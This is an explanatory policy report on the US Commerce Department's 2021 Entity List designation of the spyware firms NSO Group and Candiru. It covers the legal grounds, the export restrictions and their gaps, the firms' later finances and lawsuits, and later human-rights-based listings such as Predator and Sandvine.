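# The US blacklisting of NSO Group and Candiru as a precedent for human-rights export controls on AI

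## What the two firms sold and how the Entity List works

In November 2021 the US Department of Commerce put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American items. Both companies sell commercial spyware, software that secretly takes data from a person's phone or computer and that private firms market mostly to governments. The department said it listed them because government customers had used the spyware against journalists, activists and officials. Export controls had mostly served to keep weapons and sensitive technology from dangerous buyers, so the listing raised the question of whether the department could treat sellers of AI surveillance systems or AI hacking tools the same way.

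The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since grown to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

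### The products and the evidence of misuse

NSO's product is Pegasus, which infects mobile phones. Polish government experts found that it can collect a wide range of data without the user's knowledge or consent, according to the National Prosecutor's Office's summary of their opinions, *Opinie biegłych ABW dotyczące bezpieczeństwa i funkcjonowania systemu Pegasus*. Some infections are "zero-click", meaning the phone's owner does not have to open a link or press anything.

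Candiru kept a lower profile, but a leaked sales proposal and a copy of its software revealed more about its product. Researchers at the University of Toronto recovered the copy from the hard drive of a politically active person in Western Europe and described it in Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021). On a Windows computer, the spyware could copy files, export messages from the encrypted messaging app Signal, and steal passwords and cookies from common browsers. Microsoft, which analysed the same software, found that it could also send messages from the victim's email and social media accounts. The company reportedly also sold versions for iPhones, Android phones, Macs and cloud accounts.

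Candiru's leaked proposal had a base price of €16 million, which allowed a customer to attempt unlimited infections but monitor only ten devices at a time. Another €1.5 million bought 15 more devices and one more country, and €5.5 million bought 25 more devices and five more countries. For a further €1.5 million, the customer could run any command on a target's computer. Citizen Lab pointed out that a customer could use this to plant incriminating files. Candiru was therefore setting by contract how many people a government could watch at once and where. The proposal also ruled out operations in the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran, although Microsoft found victims in Iran.

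Candiru sold only to governments. Citizen Lab collected reports that pointed to Uzbekistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as likely customers. The Israeli government has a say in such sales. It reportedly holds a veto over NSO's choice of customers (Smalley 2026, *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*), and Israeli officials pressed the company to restore a Saudi contract that it had paused over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. When the United States listed the two firms, it was therefore acting against sales that an ally could have stopped.

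By late 2021, public evidence of misuse had come from several sources. After attackers used WhatsApp to deliver Pegasus in 2019, Citizen Lab counted more than 100 cases, across at least 20 countries, in which the spyware had been used against journalists and human rights defenders (Business Insider, *The shadowy firm behind WhatsApp hack is involved in 100 other spyware*). According to *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware* (Capito, Van Grack and Wren, 2021), the Pegasus Project, published by a consortium of news organisations in July 2021, found that governments had used Pegasus to hack dozens of smartphones belonging to journalists, activists and people close to Khashoggi.

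Microsoft counted at least 100 victims of Candiru's spyware, a figure often credited to Citizen Lab, which reported it. The victims were in ten places, including Palestine, Israel, Lebanon, Yemen, Spain, the United Kingdom and Singapore, and they included human rights defenders, dissidents, journalists and politicians. The Record's *Windows spyware and zero-days linked to prodigious Israeli hack-for-hire company* adds academics and embassy workers. Citizen Lab also found 764 web domains that it tied to Candiru and its customers with moderate to high confidence, some of them posing as Amnesty International, the Black Lives Matter movement and United Nations bodies. This kind of evidence is better for identifying what infected a device and whom the operators hoped to lure than for identifying which government gave the order. Citizen Lab cautioned that the domains pointed to the likely countries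 of the targets, not necessarily those of the operators.

### The dispute over who operates Pegasus

NSO maintains that only its customers operate its spyware. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, quotes a company spokesperson who said in 2024 that Pegasus "is operated solely by our clients" and that neither NSO nor its employees can see the intelligence it gathers. WhatsApp, which had sued NSO in 2019, argued in court in 2024 that NSO operates the spyware itself. Amnesty International, which studied NSO's internal documents, says that NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and relays data, and that it monitors customers' systems.

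Poland has since produced the most detailed official account. Its prosecutors allege that the previous government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) reports the technical findings they published in October 2026. They found that NSO alone controlled the server module that infected phones, that the Polish agency running the operation lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts, and that the collected data left the country through servers abroad. The prosecutors concluded that NSO had "technical access" to the material, but they could not say that it had ever obtained the contents of a particular case.

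On 2 December 2026 Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who was a target of the surveillance, went further and wrote that NSO "had full access" to the information. The prosecutors' published findings support the claim that NSO could have read the data, but don't establish that it did. NSO did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

BIS accused the two firms of developing and supplying spyware that governments then misused. It did not accuse them of running the operations, so the finding against NSO stands even if the company's account of its own role is right.

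### The legal test and the vote

The Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted NSO Group and Candiru through *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), a final rule of under three pages in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (86 FR 60759). The rule took effect on the day it was published, 4 November 2021. It amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items, under section 744.11(b) of those regulations.

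Under section 744.11, the government may list a foreign entity if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that the entity has taken part, is taking part, or poses a significant risk of taking part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This is a low standard, far short of proof at trial. American courts use the phrase "specific and articulable facts" for the grounds a police officer needs to stop someone in the street. Officials need particular facts rather than a hunch, but they don't need a conviction or even an offence. The conduct doesn't have to involve an American product either, since the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in its FAQs that an entity can be listed for activities unrelated to items under US export jurisdiction.

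The section comes with five examples of listable conduct, which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*. They include support for terrorism, certain dealings in conventional weapons and obstruction of American inspections. Spyware is not among them. The examples are only illustrative, though, so the general test was enough for NSO and Candiru. (The current text also names the protection of human rights as a foreign policy interest, wording that BIS added after 2021.)

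In a one-sentence finding on the two firms, BIS wrote that "investigative information" had shown that they developed and supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it "to maliciously target" government officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. BIS named no victim, customer country or date. It did not publish the investigative information or cite the Pegasus Project or Citizen Lab. The kinds of people it listed as targets overlap a good deal with those in the public reports, but the rule does not show how much of the case came from those reports and how much from intelligence.

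In the press release *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the tools had enabled "transnational repression", a government's targeting of dissidents, journalists or activists outside its own borders. That phrase, the best known about the listing, does not appear in the rule itself. The same rule listed two other companies, Positive Technologies of Russia and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy of Singapore, for trafficking in tools for breaking into computer systems.

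An interagency panel, the End-User Review Committee, decides which firms are on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee can add an entry by majority vote, but removing or changing one requires a unanimous vote. Under the procedures in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a department that loses a vote can appeal to a higher interagency committee, then to a review board and finally to the President. The two higher bodies do not need unanimity, so a single department can delay a removal but may not be able to prevent it if the others appeal.

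Neither firm had a formal chance to respond before the listing took effect. American agencies must ordinarily publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before a final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from those steps, and BIS relied on the exemption. A listed firm can later ask the committee in writing to remove it, with supporting evidence, as NSO has tried to do. The regulations allow removal if the firm has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it. The restrictions stay in force while the committee considers the request, and the firm cannot appeal a refusal through the ordinary procedure in the EAR.

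### What a listed firm cannot buy

Some export controls, called item controls, depend on what the item is, whoever receives it. In October 2021, for example, BIS issued controls on products that deliver or generate "intrusion software". End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item, such as build a missile. The Entity List is an end-user control, which depends on who receives the item, so even an ordinary office printer can need a licence if the recipient is on the list.

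BIS imposed the broadest licence requirement on NSO and Candiru, covering all items subject to the EAR. These include American goods, software and technology, many of them even when already abroad, and some foreign products made with American technology. BIS allowed no licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let exporters ship many controlled items without applying for a licence. It also set a presumption of denial, so it will refuse an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it.

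Suppose NSO wants to buy twenty servers from a manufacturer in Texas, a software-testing program to install at its offices in Herzliya, and new phones for testing Pegasus. Before November 2021, the sellers could mostly have shipped ordinary commercial versions of all three to Israel without an export licence. Now they must apply for one and should expect a refusal.

If NSO instead buys the same servers from a reseller in Tel Aviv that has them in stock, the sale still needs a licence, because the EAR cover transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. If the reseller is in Germany, the shipment to Israel is a "reexport" and also needs a licence. The requirement applies even if the reseller is neither American nor on the list, because it depends on NSO's role in the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end-user. A reseller that acts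 as a front for NSO is probably breaking the regulations itself, and so is a Texas manufacturer that sells to the reseller knowing where the servers will end up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not prohibit a shop in New York from selling a phone to a visiting NSO employee. The employee would need a licence to take the phone home to Israel, though, and a shop that knew of the plan could also be in violation.

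The restriction covers only items subject to the EAR. A phone shipped from the United States is subject to the EAR, but one that a Korean company assembles in Asia and sells in Tel Aviv may not be. BIS has written special rules for some listed companies that cover more foreign-made products, and it marks those companies' entries with footnotes. The 2021 entries for NSO and Candiru had no such footnote. Capito and colleagues, three lawyers writing in the month of the listing, expected it to hurt the two firms much less than an earlier listing had hurt the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, because spyware makers might find components and technology elsewhere.

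Cloud computing is a bigger gap, because NSO may need no licence at all if it rents time on an American company's servers instead of buying servers. Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the Export Implications of Cloud Computing* explains that, under BIS guidance, providing computing capacity is not in itself subject to the EAR. According to the lawyer Thomas DeButts, BIS confirmed in a November 2014 advisory opinion that letting a customer use a program only on the provider's servers does not export the program to the customer. Downloading the program to a machine in Herzliya would export it, and giving the customer access to the provider's non-public technical data might also count as an export.

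This guidance is older than the NSO listing, and BIS does not discuss cloud services in its Entity List FAQs, so a careful provider would check before relying on it. Capito and colleagues thought the listing could hamper NSO's use of "certain computing and software services". It may well do so, because BIS tells American companies to treat any transaction with a listed entity as a warning sign. But a cloud company that turned NSO away because of that warning would be making a business decision rather than obeying a licence requirement.

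### What stays lawful, and how Treasury sanctions differ

The listing limits what NSO and Candiru can receive, but not what they can sell or whom they can deal with. American companies may still do business with a listed firm, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that entity". BIS has no authority over imports. The listing does not itself forbid bank transfers to or from the firm, although financing a shipment that one knows to be illegal is a violation.

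BIS does not mention investment in the FAQs. The listing alone may well discourage an American fund from buying shares in NSO, lending it money or holding its assets, but it does not prohibit these activities, because they are not exports and so fall outside the scope of BIS's powers.

Treasury sanctions are far harsher than an Entity List designation. When the Treasury puts a company on its Specially Designated Nationals list, Americans generally may not deal with it at all, and anyone in the United States who holds its property must freeze it. That would rule out the purchases, loans, investments and cloud contract. People often describe NSO as "sanctioned" or "blacklisted", which is fair shorthand, but the 2021 rule froze none of its assets.

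### Aliases and subsidiaries

Spyware companies change names easily. Candiru registered under five names between 2014 and 2020, most recently Saito Tech. BIS included all five in the company's entry, along with Greenwick Solutions and Tabatha, which look like alternative spellings of two of the Hebrew names. The licence requirement applies to all seven aliases as well as the main name.

Under BIS's long-standing approach, a listing covers a firm's branches and divisions but not its legally distinct subsidiaries, sister companies or parents, unless they act as fronts. BIS did not include Candiru's subsidiary Sokoto in the 2021 entry, although Citizen Lab had identified it four months earlier. NSO's entry had no aliases, although the company was also known as Q Cyber Technologies. An exporter could therefore lawfully ship to a separate affiliate of either firm, provided the goods were not going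 on to the listed company.

In September 2025 BIS moved to close this gap by replacing the "legally distinct" standard with an ownership test, which automatically extends the restrictions on a listed firm to any affiliate in which listed firms hold 50% or more (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Decoding BIS's New 50 Percent Rule* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that the test was modelled on the Treasury's 50% rule for sanctioned companies. The change was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. In November 2026 BIS prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If the suspension then lapses, a subsidiary such as Sokoto would come under the restrictions without BIS having to name it, as long as Candiru owns at least half.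 The test does not extend the restrictions to a listed firm's owners, so a company that owns NSO could still buy American goods for itself.

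## What the listing did to NSO Group and Candiru

Capito and colleagues predicted in November 2021 that the two spyware makers would suffer less than Huawei because they could find other suppliers, though they also thought the listing might deter NSO's investors. The prediction about supplies has held up well. NSO still lost roughly nine-tenths of its value between 2019 and 2025, but it was already in serious trouble at the time of the listing.

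### American supplies

The evidence on supplies is indirect because spyware makers don't publish what they buy, but outsiders could see that Candiru's spyware kept working after the listing. In July 2022, eight months after the listing, the antivirus company Avast reported that attackers had used a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser against people in the Middle East. *Tracking Candiru's DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, includes those attacks in its account of how Candiru's spyware reaches victims. It also identifies eight groups of servers linked to the spyware. Five were probably still in use in June 2025, including groups tied to Hungary and Saudi Arabia.

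NSO also stayed in business, with a few hundred staff and customers. A firm that breaks into phones mainly needs skilled engineers and phones to test on. Phones are easy to get almost anywhere, and the listing did not stop Israelis from working for either company. It may have made some equipment slower or more expensive to get, but there is no public sign that a shortage of American goods severely hampered either firm.

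### Lenders, customers and staff

In February 2019 NSO's founders and the European private equity fund Novalpina bought a majority stake in NSO in a deal that valued it at about $1 billion. In 2020 NSO's revenue was $243 million and its operating income was $99 million.

By the summer of 2021 NSO was running out of money. It had gone months without a new sale and was at risk of missing debt payments and its November payroll. Novalpina's founders had fallen out, its investors had stripped it of control, and a consultancy called Berkeley Research Group had taken over the fund's assets, including NSO. NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, suggested selling to high-risk customers that the company had previously considered unacceptable, but the consultancy refused.

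NSO had also spent most of its cash in 2021 on drone-monitoring technology and a data analytics platform, hoping to move past the Pegasus scandal, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash* (2021). Since 2019 it had stopped serving at least seven customers, whose contracts had brought in a combined $80 million to $100 million a year, equal to a third or more of its 2020 revenue. TechCrunch's *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* later reported, citing documents from the case, that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse.

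All of this was under way before 4 November 2021. In December a group of creditors told NSO's majority shareholders that the company was insolvent. Losing American supplies would not ruin a software company within a month, so the creditors were probably reacting mostly to earlier problems. The listing can only have made them more pessimistic about getting their money back. NSO went on to default on about $500 million of debt, and creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*. Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders, emerged in control that March.

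The best evidence on NSO's later finances is Yaron Shohat's sworn testimony in the WhatsApp case. Shohat became chief operating officer in May 2019 and chief executive in August 2022, according to his deposition, released by WhatsApp's parent company, Meta (2025). The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, while its bank balance fell from $8.8 million to $5.1 million. "We are struggling to keep our heads above water," Shohat testified. NSO had an incentive to look poor because it was trying to avoid a large award, but the figures are consistent with what its creditors had been saying.

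TechCrunch reports that NSO was spending about $10 million a month, mostly on salaries. If it spent at that rate throughout 2024 and lost $12 million, its revenue was roughly $110 million, less than half its 2020 revenue.

NSO's workforce shrank by about half, from about 750 employees in 2021 to between 350 and 380 by the 2025 trial. The company cut about 100 jobs in August 2022, when Hulio stepped down and it reorganised to focus on customers in NATO countries. The cuts are consistent with NSO having lost customers, and the listing was at most one reason it lost them.

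The listing did not prohibit foreign governments from buying Pegasus. Governments that wanted good relations with Washington may have hesitated, but they also had other options by then. Shohat told the jury that he believed several competitors had similar capabilities, according to Courthouse News' *Israeli spyware program takes center stage in trial over WhatsApp hacks* (2025). Israel was also reportedly restricting where its spyware firms could sell. Some of those restrictions may have been a response to American pressure, in which case the listing also hurt the firms indirectly.

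### The American market and the L3Harris talks

The listing hurt NSO most clearly by blocking its plans to get out of trouble. Besides selling to the high-risk customers, Hulio had proposed selling more to Israel's Western allies, and American police forces were the most lucrative prospect. NSO had wanted that market for years. According to The Record, Shohat testified that Francisco Partners, the American private equity firm that owned NSO from 2014 to 2019, had suggested creating an American affiliate, Westbridge, to win sales in North America. Westbridge pitched a version of Pegasus to the San Diego police in 2016, but the department found it too expensive.

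The listing ended NSO's prospects in the United States, even though American police forces could still lawfully buy Pegasus. Few public officials would want to buy spyware from a company their own government had just accused of helping to target journalists. President Biden's 2023 order restricting federal use of commercial spyware made a return harder.

NSO's other option was a sale to an American company. In 2022 the military contractor L3Harris held secret talks about buying NSO's technology and code and perhaps taking on its staff. L3Harris executives reportedly told NSO that American intelligence officials supported the deal, provided that the United States and its closest intelligence partners got the Pegasus source code and NSO's stock of undisclosed software flaws. Israel was reportedly willing to share the flaws but not the source code, and it wanted to keep control of export licences.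 After the press revealed the talks in June, the White House condemned them, and L3Harris reportedly told the government that it had dropped the bid.

The listing gave the White House a good deal of influence over L3Harris's talks to buy NSO's technology. L3Harris depends on government contracts and could hardly go ahead with a purchase that officials were calling an attempt to get around export controls. But the talks also show that American buyers still saw value in the technology after the listing, and by one account parts of the US government wanted it.

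In October 2025, NSO confirmed that American investors led by Robert Simonds, a film producer, had acquired a controlling interest in the company, in a deal reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars.

A rival's results make it harder to blame NSO's decline on weak demand for spyware. Paragon does its research in Israel, belongs to a Florida private equity firm and is not on the Entity List. Smalley (2026) reports in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that Paragon and REDLattice, the American company it merged with, had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29%. They plan to go public on Nasdaq around the end of 2026. The comparison is rough, because REDLattice has other business and Paragon never had a scandal on the scale of Pegasus.

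### The lawsuits

People sometimes credit the listing with another large setback for NSO, its loss to WhatsApp in court. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, and a federal court in California found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.25 million in punitive damages (Villegas Bravo, 2025, *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*). NSO objected that it could not pay and that the punitive award was more than 376 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court generally allows no more than four times.

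In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive. She cut it to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). Some later reports give a total of $4.4 million, which presumably includes the original compensation.

The injunction could cost NSO more than the damages. The Record, citing court filings, reported that NSO had charged customers up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to use its WhatsApp attack methods and took in at least $31 million in 2019.

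WhatsApp has struggled to enforce the injunction. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, relying on a Meta investigator who said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp did not want to reveal how he had found them, for fear of helping spyware makers avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton ruled on 16 October 2026 that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation. Coverage of the ruling mentions no appeal court decision on the original judgment, so the reduced damages and the injunction appear to stand. The status of any appeal by NSO is unclear.

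Two other cases have ended in NSO's favour for now. Apple sued in November 2021 but dropped its case in September 2024, saying continuing risked exposing "vital security information". On 30 September 2026 a court dismissed a suit by journalists at the Central American news organisation El Faro, who plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

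The WhatsApp verdict came more than three years after creditors called NSO insolvent, so it can't explain the company's earlier collapse, although years of legal fees probably worsened its finances.

### The campaign for removal

On the day it learned of the listing, NSO promised to "advocate for this decision to be reversed", as Arab News reported, and it has spent heavily on that effort. In *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) counts at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024 and at least $190,000 more in 2025. Some of that spending predates the listing.

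NSO's efforts to get off the list under President Biden failed. It sought a meeting with the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, but did not get one. It also tried to have its case raised when Biden met the Israeli prime minister in July 2022. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, NSO's lawyers asked for an urgent meeting with the secretary of state, citing the need for "cyber intelligence technology".

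NSO hoped for better treatment from the second Trump administration, but lobbyists who sought a meeting with National Security Council officials in May 2025 were also turned away. In November 2025 the company named David Friedman executive chairman. Friedman had been President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and his ambassador to Israel, and promised to use his ties to the administration to rebuild NSO's American business. Shohat left in early 2026, which let the company present itself as under new management.

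In its transparency report of January 2026, NSO made a similar case, citing its human rights compliance programme and its participation in the Pall Mall Process, a French and British initiative on the responsible use of spyware. French and British officials replied that they had never invited NSO and that anyone could have submitted comments to the public consultation. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, has said of NSO's policies that the company "still have no problem selling to autocrats". Capito and colleagues had hoped in 2021 that the listing might be a rare case of export controls changing a company's behaviour. Customers did lose access to Pegasus, but NSO had begun cutting them off by 2019, before the listing.

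People close to NSO also argue that the listing was "entirely political". They claim that the Biden administration was punishing Israel for using an effective tool against Palestinian terrorism, and that officials "never explained" the decision. The second claim is wrong, because the Bureau of Industry and Security published its reasons on the day the listing took effect. The claim is stronger if it means that officials never showed their evidence. Researchers and journalists had already documented many cases of abuse, which are enough to explain the listing without assuming hostility to Israel. Foreign policy no doubt played a part too, but it is a lawful ground for a listing.

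The new ownership has brought scrutiny from Congress. On 7 May 2026 Rep. Summer Lee (2026), the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee that oversees federal law enforcement, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. She asked for a briefing by 20 May on the American purchase of NSO, any plans for federal agencies to use its spyware, and contacts with Friedman. She noted that NSO had argued in recent court filings that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency would foreseeably use Pegasus.

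NSO still appears to be on the list. In March 2026, Panagiotopoulos described the company as listed, and SpyLedger (2026), a site that tracks surveillance firms, did the same in June. To get NSO removed, Friedman would normally need a unanimous vote of the End-User Review Committee, not just a sympathetic president.

### Whether American ownership gets round the listing

Panagiotopoulos suggests that NSO may not need to be removed from the Entity List. The list covers only foreign companies, so American ownership, perhaps combined with a new American corporate structure, could make the listing "redundant."

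A change of owner does not remove a company from the Entity List under the Export Administration Regulations. NSO, which is based in Israel, is still on the list, so Simonds and his partners need a licence to ship it American goods, like anyone else.

The owners could achieve more by moving NSO's research to a company in the United States, which could buy American equipment without exporting anything. But they would also have to move the engineers and laboratories, or they would still need licences for whatever they sent to NSO in Israel.

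It would be simpler to set up a second Israeli company and transfer the staff and software to it. The listing would not cover the new company unless it was a front for NSO. BIS's suspended 50% rule would not cover it either if listed firms owned less than half of it. BIS would have to list the company by name, which would require officials to notice it and want to act.

### Candiru since 2021

Candiru's business has already moved in this way. In April 2025 Calcalist's *Blacklisted spyware firm Candiru acquired by Integrity Partners in $30 million deal* reported that an American investment fund had bought Candiru's assets and transferred them, with all the employees, to a new company outside the American restrictions. The fund paid $10 million for the first stage, in which the staff moved. The rest, up to $30 million in total, depended on approval to transfer Candiru's export licences. The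 new company fell outside the EAR's restrictions because it was a separate legal entity, regardless of the buyer's nationality.

Recorded Future identified Integrity Labs, incorporated in Herzliya on 18 December 2024, as a likely candidate for the new company. Integrity Labs has a director named Naftali Yoran, apparently the same person as Elad Yoran, a partner in the fund. Researchers found the company through internet registration records linked to a Candiru alias. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Integrity Labs is not among the seven aliases in BIS's 2021 entry for Candiru.

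The sale price suggests that Candiru had also lost much of its value. A share sale in 2019 had valued it at about $90 million, three times the maximum the fund agreed to pay. Calcalist attributes the low price to a decline in business caused by revoked export licences and American sanctions, but does not say how much each contributed. The available staffing and revenue figures come from a former employee's lawsuit and stop in 2018, when the company had 70 employees and revenue of $20 million to $30 million.

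More is known about what the spyware has done. *Exposing AdFection*, published by the Citizen Lab in Toronto in October 2026, describes how attackers used online advertisements to infect devices at the news network Al Jazeera with Candiru's spyware. An Israeli advertising company, Discover-Tech, placed ads containing a small piece of code that sent the device's advertising ID and internet address to its server. If the device belonged to a target, the server returned attack code, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Otherwise it returned nothing, so advertising networks that inspected the ad found nothing harmful.

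Spyware attacks targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026). Citizen Lab linked the attacks to Candiru with high confidence, partly because a program recovered from one device used the same distinctive techniques as the Candiru spyware it had analysed in 2021. It did not say which government was responsible. The dates also don't show which company supplied the spyware, because the staff moved to the new firm at some point during the same period.

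The operation also depended on American services that the listing did not cover. Google had approved Discover-Tech as an advertising vendor in 2020 and removed it only in October 2026, after the researchers shared their findings. BIS did not list Discover-Tech in 2021, and selling advertising space is probably not an export of an item subject to the EAR in any case.

Recorded Future reports that Candiru has tried to get off the Entity List. There is no sign that it has succeeded, but the listing matters much less now that another company has its staff and assets.

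## How human rights became a ground for listing

The 2021 listing is widely remembered as a human rights measure, mostly because the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release described it as part of an effort "to put human rights at the center of U.S. foreign policy". The binding rule, which the bureau published the same day, does not mention human rights.

### Two readings of the 2021 listing

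The rule and the press release name the same kinds of targets, including journalists, activists, government officials and embassy workers. The press release also explains that targeting them amounted to transnational repression, which threatened "the rules-based international order". In the rule, BIS gave no such explanation before concluding that the two firms had acted against "national security or foreign policy interests", without specifying which of the two.

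The rule's wording gives some support to the human rights reading. BIS listed the Russian and Singaporean companies in the same rule for activities "counter to U.S. national security", but for NSO and Candiru it kept the broader phrase that also covers foreign policy. Foreign policy concerns, perhaps including human rights, may therefore have contributed to their listing. This evidence is thin, though, because the rule's summary applies both national security and foreign policy interests to all four companies.

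The other reading is that the listing was a counter-intelligence measure, meant to stop foreign governments spying on American officials. This reading relies on the inclusion of officials and embassy workers in BIS's list of targets. CircleID's *Biden Administration Bans Federal Agencies from Using Commercial Spyware* (2023) mentions attacks on several US embassy employees in Uganda and at least 50 federal employees targeted in ten countries. But the Uganda attacks became public only in December 2021, a month after the listing. Public accounts of Candiru's victims had included embassy workers since July 2021, without identifying them as American, and BIS may simply have repeated those accounts.

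Both motives probably mattered, and BIS did not have to choose between them, because either interest is enough under the regulations. The 2021 rule is therefore weak evidence that the United States will list a company for human rights abuses alone.

BIS had already made listings connected with human rights in 2019, when it listed Chinese companies over the repression in Xinjiang. In 2021 it did something new by listing NSO and Candiru, private companies in a friendly country, for what their customers had done. It treated supplying the spyware as sufficient grounds, and did not say that either company had intended the abuses or even known about them.

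Listing an ally's companies is diplomatically awkward, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to separate the company from the country. When it announced unrelated listings in June 2023, it said that it did not intend a listing to punish the company's home country, especially not a close ally (BIS, 2023). That distinction is harder to maintain for NSO and Candiru because the Israeli government had a say in their exports.

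### The amendment of March 2023

On 28 March 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended section 744.11 of its export regulations to state expressly that American foreign policy interests include "the protection of human rights throughout the world". It added the same words to a less visible provision in that section that lets BIS tell an exporter that a particular shipment to a particular party needs a licence.

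The amendment changed the text more than it changed BIS's powers. BIS said it was confirming a "longstanding position" and cited Entity List rules from 2012 and 2014 that mentioned human rights. Those rules are weaker precedents than BIS suggested, because they referred to "export control violations involving abuse of human rights", which is narrower than human rights abuse by itself.

A 2022 court ruling supported BIS's authority to list companies on human rights grounds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour, argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow such listings. The federal appeals court in Washington held that adding human rights violators to the list "falls comfortably within" a clause that lets the commerce secretary take other action needed to carry out the act. Esquel had to meet a demanding test by showing that BIS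 had violated a clear prohibition, and the court stressed the deference it owed the government in foreign affairs. Even so, the ruling makes it much harder for a listed company to argue that human rights are outside BIS's authority.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights*, read the amendment as confirming that human rights violations can be the "sole basis" for a listing. The eleven listings in the same rule support that reading, because BIS based them all on foreign policy interests and did not invoke national security. The listed entities were the Nicaraguan National Police, five Chinese electronics companies implicated in abuses in Xinjiang, and five companies that supplied or serviced military equipment for Burma's regime.

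The Burma listings are a clearer human rights precedent than the listing of NSO. BIS again held suppliers responsible for what a government did with their products, but this time it named the government and described the abuses, including air attacks that killed civilians.

The amendment does not require BIS to list anyone. BIS could delete the new words as easily as it added them, because export rules are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment requirements. The *Esquel* ruling would still stand if BIS deleted them.

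### Intellexa, Cytrox and Sandvine

BIS had an obvious opportunity to use the new wording four months later, on 18 July 2023, when it listed four companies behind the Predator spyware, a competitor to Pegasus. They were Intellexa's companies in Greece and Ireland and Cytrox's in Hungary and North Macedonia. All four countries are friendly to the United States, and three are NATO members, so Israel was no longer a special case.

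Yet the rule again does not mention human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) gives the ground as "trafficking in cyber exploits", meaning code that uses software flaws to break into computers. BIS used almost the same wording in 2021 for the Russian and Singaporean companies. This ground is easier to support than the finding against NSO, because BIS needs evidence only of what a company sold, not of how each customer used it.

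The human rights argument again appeared in the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds Four Entities to Entity List for Trafficking in Cyber Exploits* (2023). In it, officials said that the listings built on the November 2021 action and reaffirmed human rights as a "fundamental U.S. foreign policy interest". Officials have defended two spyware listings on human rights grounds, but no spyware rule expressly relies on those grounds.

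BIS came closer to using human rights as the ground for listing with Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for inspecting and filtering internet traffic. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS listed Sandvine on 27 February 2024 because Egypt's government used its technology for mass web monitoring and censorship, to block news and to "target political actors and human rights activists". BIS named the customer and the abuse, and it had named neither for NSO. It still cited national security alongside foreign policy.

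Sandvine was off the list within eight months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) describes what the company did to achieve this:

- It left 32 non-democratic countries and was in the process of leaving 24 more.
- It brought human rights experts into its leadership and set up a business ethics committee to vet decisions.
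- It dedicated some of its profits to protecting human rights.
- It undertook to watch for misuse in the countries where it planned to stay.

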